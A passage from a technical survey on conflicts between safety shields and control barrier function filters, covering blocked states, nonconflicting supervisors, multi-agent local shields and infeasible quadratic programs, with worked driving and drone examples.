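An agent in the conflict region may also escape by chance. From m, the car reaches c with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to s, where it can choose *long* from then on. If it keeps choosing *short*, the probability that it has reached c is about 65 per cent after ten trips through the tunnel (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and approaches 100 per cent as the trips continue. If no common action leads out of the conflict region, a block is certain to happen eventually, because the agent repeatedly faces at least a fixed positive probability of reaching a blocked state within a certain number of steps.

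W₁₂ doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a designer who can accept a small risk may find the joint shield too strict.

### Shields that are not most permissive

Suppose each shield is correct and always allows some action in its own winning region, but forbids more than it must. The environment can still force a block from every state of the conflict region, since the strategy in the proof still works when the agent has fewer actions. It may also be able to force a block from states in W₁₂, as with the extra clearance on the narrow road.

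For two given shields σ₁ and σ₂, one can find the states from which the agent can avoid a block by running the fixed-point computation with only the actions that both allow:

Z = νX. { s ∈ V : some a ∈ σ₁(s) ∩ σ₂(s) has T(s, a) ⊆ X }.

The environment can force a block from exactly the states in V \ Z. If both shields are most permissive, Z equals W₁₂. Otherwise Z can be smaller.

A shield that is stricter than necessary can also prevent a clash. Suppose the designer of shield 1 distrusts tunnels and allows only *long* in s. The shield is still correct for property 1, and combined with shield 2 it keeps the car in s forever, as the joint shield would, even though neither designer considered both collisions together. If somebody later replaces shield 1 with the most permissive shield for property 1, which is better when judged alone, the car can enter the tunnel again.

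The guarantee that no violation precedes a block depends on both shields being correct for the same model. A shield might allow an action that can lead out of its true winning region, for example because its designer's model left out gusts of wind. A violation can then happen without a blocked state before it.

### Overriding one shield

In a blocked state, the system may ignore one of the shields (a priority filter decides which by rank). If it ignores shield 2 in c, the car brakes. Shield 1 allows *brake*, so the next state, b, is in W₁ and the guarantee against a front collision still holds. But b is outside W₂, and shield 2 allows no action there. If the program intersected the masks again in b, the result would be empty, even though *stay* is safe for property 1. The program therefore has to leave shield 2 out for as long as the agent is outside W₂.

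An override doesn't always take the agent out of the winning region. Suppose the truck sometimes stops in time, so *brake* leads from c either to b or back to s. Because b remains possible, shield 2 still forbids *brake* and c is still blocked. But if the system ignores shield 2 and the truck stops, the car is back in s and both shields can resume.

The agent may also end up in a state that is outside W₂ but hasn't violated property 2 yet. From there the environment can force a violation, although it may not do so. The most permissive shield is no help in such states, since it treats all of them as lost. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) uses a strategy that wins wherever the agent can guarantee a win and elsewhere chooses actions that succeed if the environment cooperates. The paper uses this strategy to end the shield's own interventions as soon as possible, but the same principle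 could guide an agent that has left W₂.

With three or more shields, ignoring one may not be enough. If the system ignores shield 2, the agent can avoid further clashes between shields 1 and 3 only if it is in their joint winning region W₁₃. If it is in W₁ ∩ W₃ but outside W₁₃, the override only postpones the next block.

### Nonconflicting supervisors

Control theorists studied a closely related problem decades before shields existed. In *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham and Ramadge (1988) asked when a controller can be computed piece by piece if the permitted behaviour is an intersection of several restrictions. A discrete-event system, such as a production line, changes state when an event happens. A supervisor watches the events and can disable controllable ones, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown.

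The theory describes behaviour by languages, which are sets of finite strings of events. The prefix closure of a language K contains every beginning of its strings:

pre(K) = { u : uv ∈ K for some string v }.

A beginning of a string in both K₁ and K₂ is a beginning of a string in each, so pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) is always contained in pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂). Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, call two languages nonconflicting if the two sets are equal:

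pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

In other words, whenever the languages share a prefix, they also share a complete string that starts with it.

The designer marks some strings as completed tasks, and a system is nonblocking if every string it can produce has a continuation that completes a task. Two supervisors working together allow only the events that both enable, like two intersected masks. Ramadge and Wonham show that the combination of two nonblocking supervisors is nonblocking exactly when their languages of completed tasks are nonconflicting.

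This test can detect the clash in the tunnel. Let *jam* be the uncontrollable event that takes the car to c, and count a trip as completed when it ends in s, b or f. The history *short, enter, jam* is a prefix of completed trips in both languages. A supervisor for property 1 lets the trip continue with *brake*, and a supervisor for property 2 lets it continue with *drive on*. No completed trip that starts this way belongs to both languages, so the two languages conflict.

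The result is different if the languages contain every safe history instead of only completed trips. A history without a collision has no beginning with a collision, so a safety language is prefix-closed, meaning that pre(K) = K. If K₁ and K₂ are both prefix-closed, so is K₁ ∩ K₂, and therefore

pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = K₁ ∩ K₂ = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

Two prefix-closed languages thus never conflict, because any prefix they share is already a complete string in both. In the tunnel, *short, enter, jam* belongs to both safety languages, so the definition is satisfied even though the supervisors then disable both *brake* and *drive on*.

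Ramadge and Wonham draw a stronger conclusion for prefix-closed languages. The largest part of K₁ ∩ K₂ that a supervisor can enforce is the intersection of the largest enforceable parts of K₁ and K₂, so the two problems can be solved separately without losing any enforceable behavior. The corresponding equation for shields, W₁₂ = W₁ ∩ W₂, is false in the driving example.

The difference comes from whether the system may halt. A supervisor may disable every controllable event, and if no uncontrollable event is possible either, the system halts. Shield theory rules this out by definition, because a strategy must always allow some action. Halting makes sense for a production line, where an idle machine does no damage, but a moving car does not have that option. If the driving game had a *wait* action in c that kept the car safely there, both shields would allow it and the conflict region would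 be empty.

An example in Ramadge and Wonham's survey shows why supervisors need a requirement beyond safety. A cat and a mouse move through a maze, and the supervisor, which can close every door except one of the cat's, must never let them meet. It could do this by closing all the doors it controls at the start, since the cat doesn't begin in a room with the uncontrollable door. Ramadge and Wonham therefore also require that both animals always be able to return to their starting rooms. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) likewise lists the ability to reach a marked state as a separate objective.

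A shield only has to leave some action available, and marked states don't express this requirement exactly. If the designer marks every state, the language of completed tasks is prefix-closed again and the test finds nothing. If the designer marks only certain goals, the test instead requires that the system can reach one of them. Infinite strings give the right condition. Let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of infinite plays that the two shields allow, and let pre(K) be the set of finite prefixes of plays in K. The two sides of the equation are then equal exactly when the agent can continue every history that both shields allow forever while obeying both, so it never reaches a blocked state. The history that ends in c violates this condition because it has infinite continuations in K₁ and in K₂ but none in both.

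Supervisory control also has a counterpart to the conflict region. In *Modular Nonblocking Verification Using Conflict Equivalence*, Flordal and Malik define the certain conflicts of a component as the strings after which no partner can rule out blocking. In their example, two β events in a row may lead to a blocking state, so a partner must prevent the second β to avoid blocking. But after the first β, the component cannot complete its task without another, so a single β is already a certain conflict. The conflict moves back one step, as it does from c to m. Unlike the conflict region, which is defined for a particular set of properties in a particular game, certain conflicts are defined for one component and every partner it could have.

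## Conflicts between the shields of different agents

In most of the conflicts described so far, several shields restricted the same choice. When each agent has its own shield, each shield restricts a different choice. For example, a shield for car 1 limits car 1's acceleration and a shield for car 2 limits car 2's, so neither can forbid an action that the other requires.

With n agents, a joint action is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) that contains one action per agent. If shield i allows agent i the set Mᵢ(s) in state s, the agents can together take exactly the joint actions in

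M₁(s) × M₂(s) × … × Mₙ(s).

The product of the agents' local masks is empty only if one of the masks is empty. If every combination of individual actions is legal, non-empty masks therefore always leave at least one legal joint action, and a blocked state cannot occur. Some models do not allow every combination. For example, if two robots stand at the same crate and the model has no transition in which both lift it, the masks {lift} and {lift} leave no legal joint action.

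The conflict then appears earlier, when the designer computes the shields. Each agent's shield has to guarantee safety without controlling the other agents, so the computation treats them as part of the environment and assumes worst-case behavior. Sometimes no action is guaranteed to be safe under that assumption, so the agent has no shield. In other cases a shield exists but forbids actions that would be safe given what the other agents actually do.

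### An example with one unsafe joint action

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a minimal example in which two agents simultaneously choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team's reward is highest for (1, 0). The earlier junction, which either of two cars may enter but not both, has this form, with 1 for entering and 0 for waiting. The difficulty arises because neither agent controls the other. Both agents observe the whole state, unlike in the similar example from Brorholt and colleagues, where the difficulty came from limited observation.

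A mask computed for agent 1 alone can allow only actions that are safe against both choices of agent 2. It must therefore exclude action 1, which is unsafe if agent 2 also chooses 1. The same holds for agent 2, so local masks leave only (0, 0) and the team loses its best joint action.

If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1's mask has to be safe only against 0, so it can again contain both actions.

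| Obligation | Mask of agent 1 | Mask of agent 2 | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {0} | {0} | (0, 0) |
| agent 2 always chooses 0 | {0, 1} | {0} | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| agent 1 always chooses 0 | {0} | {0, 1} | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| central shield for both | – | – | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |

Merging the masks from the second and third rows to match the central shield would give each agent {0, 1} and allow (1, 1). For a single agent, the union of all correct shields is also correct, but local masks lack this property, so someone has to decide which agent must yield.

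In other cases the local masks are empty. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a given action. With two agents, either both must pick it or neither. Agent 2 can break the rule whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no safe action, although a central shield would allow two joint actions.

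Melcer and colleagues observe that there is always a simple way to avoid conflicts if a central shield exists. A central shield always allows at least one safe joint action, so the designer can choose one in advance for every state and assign each agent its part. The agents need no communication as long as each can work out the shield's current state from what it observes. Splitting the shield this way leaves the agents with fewer allowed actions but keeps all the winning states.

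Fixing everything in advance leaves the agents nothing to learn, so the paper's algorithm then enlarges the masks. It considers individual actions one at a time, adding each one only if every joint action this makes possible is safe and the agents can still tell which state the shield is in. In a grid world where two agents had 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed 23.30 of them on average and the decentralised one 22.07. Agents trained under the two kinds of shield mostly earned similar rewards.

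### The car platoon

Brorholt and colleagues study a platoon of n cars in one lane, numbered from back to front. The environment controls the front car. Each of the remaining cars has an agent that every second picks an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so the cars can reverse. Car i observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap dᵢ between them. When a gap reaches zero, both cars become damaged, stop and no longer respond to their agents. The global property requires 0 < dᵢ < 200 for every gap.

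If each car must keep the gap ahead of it within these limits, which is the obvious way to divide this property, a shield exists for the rearmost car but not for a car in the middle. The car behind may crash into the middle car, and a damaged car cannot move out of the way if the car ahead reverses.

The fixed-point computation therefore removes the damaged states. It removes the remaining states in later rounds, because the car ahead can force car i to slow down and the car behind can then hit it. No states are left, so the winning region is empty. Brorholt and colleagues note that letting car i observe the gap behind it wouldn't help, because it still could not stop the car behind.

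The solution is to compute the shields from back to front. Car 1 has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. It guarantees 0 < d₁ < 200, so car 1 never hits car 2. The designer then removes from car 2's model every transition that the most permissive shield for this guarantee forbids. In the reduced model nothing hits car 2 from behind, so car 2 also has a shield. Its guarantee protects car 3, and so on up the platoon. All the cars have the same task, so one shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, works for all nine controlled cars in a ten-car platoon.

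The order matters because mutual assumptions can be unsound. If each car at the junction assumed that the other would prevent a collision, both shields would allow entry, and the cars could enter together. With an order, each agent relies only on guarantees that were proved without assuming its own.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* allows agents to rely on each other in a circle, but checks all their obligations at once. It computes the largest set of states where every obligation still holds and the agents have non-empty masks such that every combination of allowed actions leads back into the set. At the junction, this check rejects giving both agents the mask {0, 1}, because that would allow the joint action (1, 1).

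Sometimes an agent has to guarantee more than the global property requires. In another case study by Brorholt and colleagues, ten chemical production units, each with a storage tank, pass material along a network. The global property is that no tank overflows and that tanks 9 and 10, which supply consumers, never run dry. The agent at tank 9 cannot keep its tank from running dry on its own, because its one external supplier cannot always meet the demand. The other tanks must therefore never run dry either. Brorholt and colleagues call finding such local properties an art and supply them by hand.

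### Benchmarks without local shields

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* automates part of this search by generating candidate sets of obligations and keeping those that pass its check. For its version of the platoon, 22 of 12,001 candidates passed.

The paper tests the method on six cooperative benchmarks and compares it with factorised shields, which give each agent a local mask that is safe whatever its teammates do. In three of the six benchmarks, no factorised shield existed for the chosen safety properties.

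| Benchmark | Safety property | Why a local shield fails | Obligation that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | an unloaded robot must not keep blocking a robot that is queuing with a requested shelf | whether it still blocks depends on both robots' moves, and none of its own moves is safe against every move of the other | the robots commit to yielding in the queue |
| Connector (agents lay routes on a grid) | each agent's reserved route stays clear | the owner of a route cannot force a teammate off it | teammates keep off the reserved route |
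| Pressure Plate (two agents hold doors open for a runner) | until somebody reaches the goal, a runner in or behind a doorway can always go back | a door closes when the teammate on its plate steps off | the teammates stay on their plates until then |

In Pressure Plate, the ordinary shields instead enforce a stricter property, under which the runner never enters or passes a doorway. This is safe, but it also keeps the runner from reaching its goal.

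Factorised shields did exist for Flatland (trains on a shared track), Level-Based Foraging (agents that collect food together) and the platoon. The platoon result doesn't contradict Brorholt and colleagues, because the two models differ. The newer model has only three cars, none of them can reverse, and a run ends at the first violation. Whether a local shield exists can thus depend on details of the model as well as the task.

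### Assigning responsibility

All these remedies make some agent's shield responsible for preventing each danger, and the other shields may assume that it does. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* accepts an assignment only if the obligations together imply the global property and the agents can meet all of them from the start. If the obligations don't imply the property, there may be a danger that no agent has to prevent. If the agents can't meet them all, some agent is responsible for something beyond its control, as a middle car in the platoon would be if it had to prevent collisions from behind.

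A fixed order of precedence is one way to make the assignment. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, compares it to a stop sign, where drivers know in advance who goes first. The highest-priority agent gets as many actions as possible, as long as every other agent keeps at least one safe action. At the junction, giving agent 1 priority produces the masks {0, 1} and {0}, the same masks that agent 2's commitment produces.

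Road traffic is a larger case. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of the minimum requirements for every self-driving car. As *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains, a single car on a public road cannot ensure absolute safety because it cannot avoid every situation in which others might hit it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure only that the car will never cause an accident.

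The same paper describes motion planners whose predictions exclude any behaviour for which another driver would be solely responsible. Brorholt and colleagues similarly delete the transitions in which the car behind crashes into car i. In the platoon, the car behind has a shield that enforces the assumption that it will not crash into car i, but on a road it may have a careless human driver. A car that follows RSS can therefore still be in a collision, although it will not have caused it.

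In the driving example, the clash in state c disappears if the designer assumes that the truck leaves the car enough room to stop. A shield in the truck could guarantee that it does.

According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the rules of RSS would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. This requires a car's duties toward several neighbours to be compatible. Within one lane, they are compatible if every driver is responsible for the gap ahead. Each car ahead then sets an upper limit on acceleration and the car behind sets none, so a driver who obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that RSS prevents collisions in the longitudinal direction.

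That proof doesn't cover sideways movement, where a car's duties can conflict. If one neighbour drifts in from the left and another from the right, the car may have to move away from both, and the steering ranges that are safe for each may not overlap. Rules that are correct for each pair of cars don't resolve this conflict. *Algorithmic Ethics* adds that the RSS proposal states its rules using equations of motion rather than a formal logic, which makes it impossible to derive their logical consequences.

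### Standstill and oscillation

Local shields can also fail without risking an unsafe action. At the junction without a commitment, the shields allow each car only to wait. When both wait, the state and therefore the masks stay the same, so the cars wait forever. This is a standstill, in which permitted actions exist but none makes progress on the task.

A standstill differs from a blocked state, where no action is permitted, and from endless oscillation (livelock), where agents keep moving but only return to earlier states.

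| Failure | Permitted actions | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked state | none that all shields allow | something other than the shields determines the next action | the car in state c |
| Standstill | only actions without progress | the agents stay where they are | both cars at the junction may only wait |
| Oscillation | may include useful ones | the agents move in a cycle | two robots in a corridor keep stepping to the same side |

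The robots in the corridor could get past each other if one of them stood still for a moment, so a better policy can end the oscillation. The standstill at the junction would remain even under a better policy, because the masks rule out the action needed to end it.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) reports an experiment in which shields had this effect. Agents on a small grid had to reach their targets without ever entering the same cell. They couldn't communicate and saw only the cells within a radius R. A conservative shield, P₁, often forced the agents to stay in place. Another, P₂, allowed as much as the method could guarantee to be safe. The agents chose at random among the permitted actions. A "shield failure" means a local shield had no safe set of actions to permit.

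| 4 × 4 grid | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, R = 2 | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| | P₁ | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| | P₂ | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 agents, R = 1 | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| | P₁ | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| | P₂ | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

Under P₁ the agents never collided and always had a permitted action, yet they reached their targets less often than with no shield. In a separate test on a 3 × 3 grid, policies trained under P₁ did only slightly better than random ones. Yang and Yoshida attribute this to the limits on movement. They don't count how many of the unsuccessful runs ended in a permanent standstill, so some of the agents in those runs may only have been slow. Under P₂, by contrast, agents often had no safe action when there were three of them and their view was short.

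Agents can also end up waiting at the borders between shields that each cover one part of a map. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes an agent whose move is safe only if another agent succeeds in crossing into the neighbouring part. The two shields share no information, so the first agent's shield assumes that the crossing will fail and rejects the move.

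Xiao and colleagues merge the shields of agents that come close to each other and split them again when the agents move apart. In their grid worlds, no agents collided with either kind of shield, but agents with merging shields reached their goals in fewer steps. If all the agents gather in one place, however, the merged shield becomes a central one, with the usual drawbacks. The merged shields also look only k steps ahead, which, as Brorholt and colleagues point out, does not guarantee safety indefinitely.

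### Why safety properties alone do not exclude a standstill

Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, in a bad prefix. But however long the cars at the junction have waited, one of them may still cross in the next step, so no finite prefix shows that they will wait forever.

If, for every number k, a safety property permits the cars to wait k steps and then cross, it also permits them to wait forever. Otherwise, for some k, waiting k steps would be a bad prefix. But the property permits the cars to cross after those k steps, so the prefix cannot be bad. The same argument applies to oscillation, with k rounds of sidestepping in place of k steps of waiting.

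A deadline avoids the problem, because "one car crosses within 20 steps" is a safety property. Twenty steps without a crossing form a bad prefix. The shield then has to count steps, and the agents must be able to meet the deadline. At the junction, neither car can guarantee this alone. If car 2 waits until the last step, car 1 has to enter, and car 2 may enter at the same moment. No local shield can therefore enforce the deadline, and the designer discovers this during synthesis, rather than after the cars come to a standstill.

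A safety property can also forbid particular states. In the Flatland benchmark, the safety property of *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is that no train is ever deadlocked. A shield for this property keeps the trains out of states labeled as deadlocked in the model, but it doesn't require a train with free track ahead to move.

Commitments have the same limit. If car 2 commits to always waiting, it stays at the junction even after car 1 has gone. A better commitment would be to wait until car 1 has crossed, but the safety part of linear temporal logic can express this only with a "weak until", which also holds if car 1 never crosses. If car 1 is free to go but never does, car 2 satisfies this commitment by waiting forever.

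## Conflicts between continuous safety filters

The shields discussed so far choose from a finite list of actions, but a car can accelerate by any amount within a range. Engineers often protect such systems with a safety filter, which changes a proposed input only as much as needed to satisfy safety constraints. A common design combines control barrier functions with quadratic programs, as in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). Two barrier functions can conflict, as two shields can.

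### From a barrier function to a filter

Suppose the state x of a system changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the input, f describes how the system moves by itself and g describes the effect of the input. A barrier function h gives every state a number that is non-negative exactly in the safe states. The filter requires

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

for some constant α > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly, and on the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. The inequality implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts safe stays safe. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has an input that satisfies the inequality.

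In a fixed state the inequality is linear in u, so the permitted inputs normally form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a point, line or plane. From this half-space the filter takes the input closest to the one that the ordinary controller proposes:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the inequality above.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Each additional barrier adds a half-space, and the solution must lie in all the half-spaces. If the half-spaces have no point in common, the program is infeasible and the filter returns no input.

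### Two barriers and one acceleration

State c of the driving example has a continuous version. A car drives at speed v towards a stopped car at distance d₁. A truck follows at distance d₂ with constant speed w. The car's only input is its acceleration u, between −8 and 4 m/s². With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, let

h₁ = d₁ − v and h₂ = d₂ − (w − v).

While h₁ ≥ 0, the car, at its present speed, is at least one second away from the stopped car. While h₂ ≥ 0, the truck needs at least one second to catch up. The barriers include the speeds because acceleration changes a gap only through the speed. High-order barrier functions give the same inequalities by applying the barrier rule to the gap and then again to the result.

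The rate of change is −v − u for h₁ and v − w + u for h₂. With α = 1, the two constraints become

u ≤ d₁ − 2v and u ≥ 2(w − v) − d₂.

Suppose v = 10 and w = 15, and the car holds its speed for one second.

| Time | d₁ | d₂ | Front barrier | Rear barrier | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 28 | 13 | u ≤ 8 | u ≥ −3 | −3 to 4 |
| 0.5 s | 23 | 10.5 | u ≤ 3 | u ≥ −0.5 | −0.5 to 3 |
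| 1 s | 18 | 8 | u ≤ −2 | u ≥ 2 | none |

After one second both barriers are still positive (h₁ = 8 and h₂ = 3), and the car could satisfy either constraint alone. But one requires braking and the other requires acceleration, so the program is infeasible, which is the continuous form of a blocked state.

Adding the two constraints eliminates u and leaves the condition d₁ + d₂ ≥ 2w. The sum d₁ + d₂ is the distance between the truck and the stopped car, which shrinks by 15 metres per second whatever the car does. It falls below 30 metres after 0.73 seconds. The car has a wide range of permitted accelerations at time 0, but none of them prevents the clash.

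A larger α delays the clash. For general α the condition is α(d₁ + d₂ − w) ≥ w, so with α = 2 the car in the last row may again choose any acceleration from −1 to 4. The clash then comes 0.23 seconds later, when d₁ + d₂ is 22.5 metres. No α can delay it past the point where d₁ + d₂ is 15 metres, because h₁ + h₂ is then zero and still falling. Since the truck never slows down, a collision is certain and this is a specification conflict. If the truck were braking at 8 m/s² and the filter's model included this, the rear constraint in the last row would be u ≥ −6, and the car could brake at any rate from 2 to 6 m/s².

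### A certificate of infeasibility

Adding inequalities until the input cancels works in general. Write every constraint, including the limits of the actuators (the engine and brakes, in a car), as aᵢ · u ≤ bᵢ. Farkas' lemma states that no u satisfies all of them exactly when there are weights yᵢ ≥ 0 with

Σ yᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σ yᵢbᵢ < 0.

One direction holds because, if some u satisfied every constraint, the weighted sum of the constraints would give 0 ≤ Σ yᵢbᵢ, which is false. In the last row of the table, the constraints are u ≤ −2 and −u ≤ −2, and adding them with both weights equal to 1 gives 0 ≤ −4.

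Anyone can check such weights by addition, without solving the program again. The constraints with positive weight are the ones that conflict, and by Helly's theorem, m + 1 of them are enough to show a conflict when there are m inputs. The same weights can also show a conflict in many states at once, as the condition d₁ + d₂ < 2w does for the car.

*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) lists the possible causes of infeasibility in a program with two constraints. If the input is unbounded, the program is infeasible only if the input has no effect on one of the constraints, or if the two constraints push the input in exactly opposite directions and require incompatible amounts. A bound on the input can also make the program infeasible, because two constraints that push in different directions may both be satisfied only by inputs that the actuators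 cannot deliver.

Yang and He (2026) use the certificate as a warning in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*. Their margin is the largest amount by which one admissible input can satisfy all the constraints at once. A negative margin means the program is infeasible. For the car in the last row, the margin is −2 m/s², reached at u = 0, where each constraint is violated by 2 m/s².

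In one of Yang and He's test cases, a drone must stay within 500 metres of two fixed points and is flying away from both at about 20 m/s. The joint margin is currently 12.0 m/s². Following the ordinary filter's command would reduce it to −0.19 half a second later, when the drone could still satisfy either constraint alone but not both. Yang and He's controller instead predicts the next margin for each of nine commands and picks the command closest to the ordinary filter's among those that keep the margin above a chosen threshold. The chosen command gives a next margin of 1.46.

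They also simulated a demanding task for four drones from 20 starting positions. The ordinary filter's program became infeasible in every run, while the predictive controller completed all 20. But the controller predicts only one step ahead, and Yang and He don't prove that its program stays feasible after that. For the car between the truck and the stopped car, a one-step forecast would come too late, because by then every acceleration leads to the clash.

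### When barriers are provably compatible

A designer would rather know in advance that the program is always feasible. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, prove this for systems that must keep several outputs, such as height and tilt, each between a fixed lower and upper limit. There must be as many outputs as inputs, and the inputs must affect the outputs in linearly independent directions. (Formally, the outputs have a vector relative degree.)

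The proof uses the same kind of weighted sum. Because the directions are independent, the input cancels only if the two constraints on each output have equal weights. Their sum is then a positive multiple of the upper limit minus the lower limit. This difference is positive, so no certificate of infeasibility exists. The car fails this test because its limits move. If the truck were parked, the two constraints would sum to d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0, which always holds.

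Cohen and colleagues apply the result to a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has two inputs, thrust and turning moment. The filter keeps its height and tilt within limits, provided the tilt stays below 90 degrees, the angle at which thrust no longer affects height. Tilt is one of the two outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover limiting both height and horizontal position directly. The result also assumes unbounded inputs. If its brakes are weak enough, even a car between two parked vehicles can end up with no permitted acceleration.

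*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies linear systems with linear safety limits. It includes actuator limits and allows several constraints to act along one input direction. Constraints along the same direction reduce to one interval between the tightest bounds. If the directions are linearly independent and the actuators can set each one independently, the program is feasible exactly when every such interval overlaps the range the actuators can reach.

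For these systems the comparison of bounds gives linear inequalities in the state, so a linear program can check the whole admissible set for conflicts in advance. This set contains the states where all the barrier functions are non-negative. The same program can choose the final gains, which correspond to α in the car example. Raising them relaxes the constraints inside the admissible set but has no effect where the barrier functions are zero. If the constraints clash at such a point, as the car's two barriers do at 15 metres, no final gain removes the conflict and the designer has to change something else.

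One of the paper's examples has five constraints and one input, an acceleration between −2 and 2. In the original design, the admissible set contains a state in which one constraint requires an acceleration of at least 2.6. Mousavi and colleagues lower two of the earlier gains, which shrinks the admissible set and excludes that state. They show that the program is feasible throughout the smaller set if the common final gain is at least 7/19. The redesign keeps the system out of states where no allowed input satisfies every constraint, much as a joint shield keeps the car out of the tunnel.

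The system provably never leaves the admissible set if the actuator limits line up with the constraint directions, the filter uses a matching cost function and the ordinary controller is sufficiently smooth. One simulation tests the method on a nonlinear aircraft model, which the theorem does not cover. In this model, sideslip and sideways load both depend on the rudder direction. A filter that enforced only the limits on roll rate and sideslip let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. The new filter kept all three quantities within their limits.

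For other systems, checking every state in a region is harder. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which compatibility at sampled corner points extends to every state between them, so checking those points is enough.

### Conflicts of zero volume

*Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (Harms, Jacquet and Alexis, 2025) accepts that conflicts exist and shows that they are rare in a geometric sense. In the paper, a four-rotor drone has to avoid obstacles while keeping its thrust above a minimum. The method merges all the obstacles into one barrier function, using a smooth approximation of the minimum function, so the program has only two constraints.

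These two constraints can conflict only if the merged obstacle lies exactly on the axis along which the rotors push. The drone may then need less thrust than the minimum to avoid the obstacle, and turning doesn't help at that instant. In any other position, it can also use its turning rate. Harms and colleagues prove that the conflicting configurations form a null set (one with zero volume) and that the drone can leave this set at once. While the drone is in the set, the filter has to relax one of the constraints.

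The proof treats the smooth minimum as exact and assumes no bounds on the inputs apart from the thrust constraint. A small example shows how much the missing bounds matter. Let the constraints on two inputs be

u₁ ≥ 1 and −u₁ + εu₂ ≥ 0,

where ε depends on the state. They conflict only at ε = 0. But at ε = 0.01 the second input has to be at least 100, and at ε = −0.01 it has to be at most −100. If the actuator can deliver only values between −10 and 10, the program is infeasible whenever ε lies strictly between −0.1 and 0.1. The null set has become a strip with positive volume. A limit on turning rate would have the same effect on a drone whose obstacle is nearly on the thrust axis.

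A system can also still reach a set with zero volume, just as cars cross a line painted across a road even though the line has no area. In practice, the filter maintained the original distance constraints throughout both of the paper's flight experiments, one in a cluttered hallway and one in a forest with an operator who tried to crash the drone. The merged barrier function sometimes fell below zero because of wind and modelling errors.

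### Why a feasible program can still fail

A program that is feasible in every safe state still doesn't guarantee safety. Cohen and colleagues point out that the resulting controller must also be locally Lipschitz continuous, meaning that near any state, the input changes by at most a constant times the change in the state. Otherwise, the equation of motion may have no solution or several.

A filtered system can have several solutions from the same starting state. Suppose the safe states are x ≥ 0, and the system moves with velocity 0 when x ≥ 0 and −2√(−x) when x < 0. The velocity is continuous, and the barrier inequality for h = x holds in every safe state. From x = 0 the system can stay at 0, but it can also follow x(t) = −t², which leaves the safe set immediately. The velocity isn't Lipschitz at 0, because its slope grows without bound as x approaches 0 from below.

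*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that, with one barrier, the smallest input that satisfies the constraint is locally Lipschitz if the system's functions are too and the input always affects the barrier. With several barriers, *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) assumes that the active constraints, those that hold with equality at the solution, have linearly independent directions. In the pair of constraints with ε, this independence disappears as ε approaches 0, and the filter's second input jumps from large negative to large positive values as ε passes through 0.

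In Cohen and colleagues' setting, the constraints are independent because an output cannot be at the limit of both its constraints at once. Bounds on the input can destroy this independence by adding constraints in directions that other constraints already cover. The 2016 paper on barrier-based quadratic programs therefore notes that it cannot guarantee Lipschitz continuity once it adds an input limit. *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) replaces the quadratic program with a different convex program whose solution is Lipschitz continuous without special assumptions on the constraint matrices.

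### Undesired equilibria

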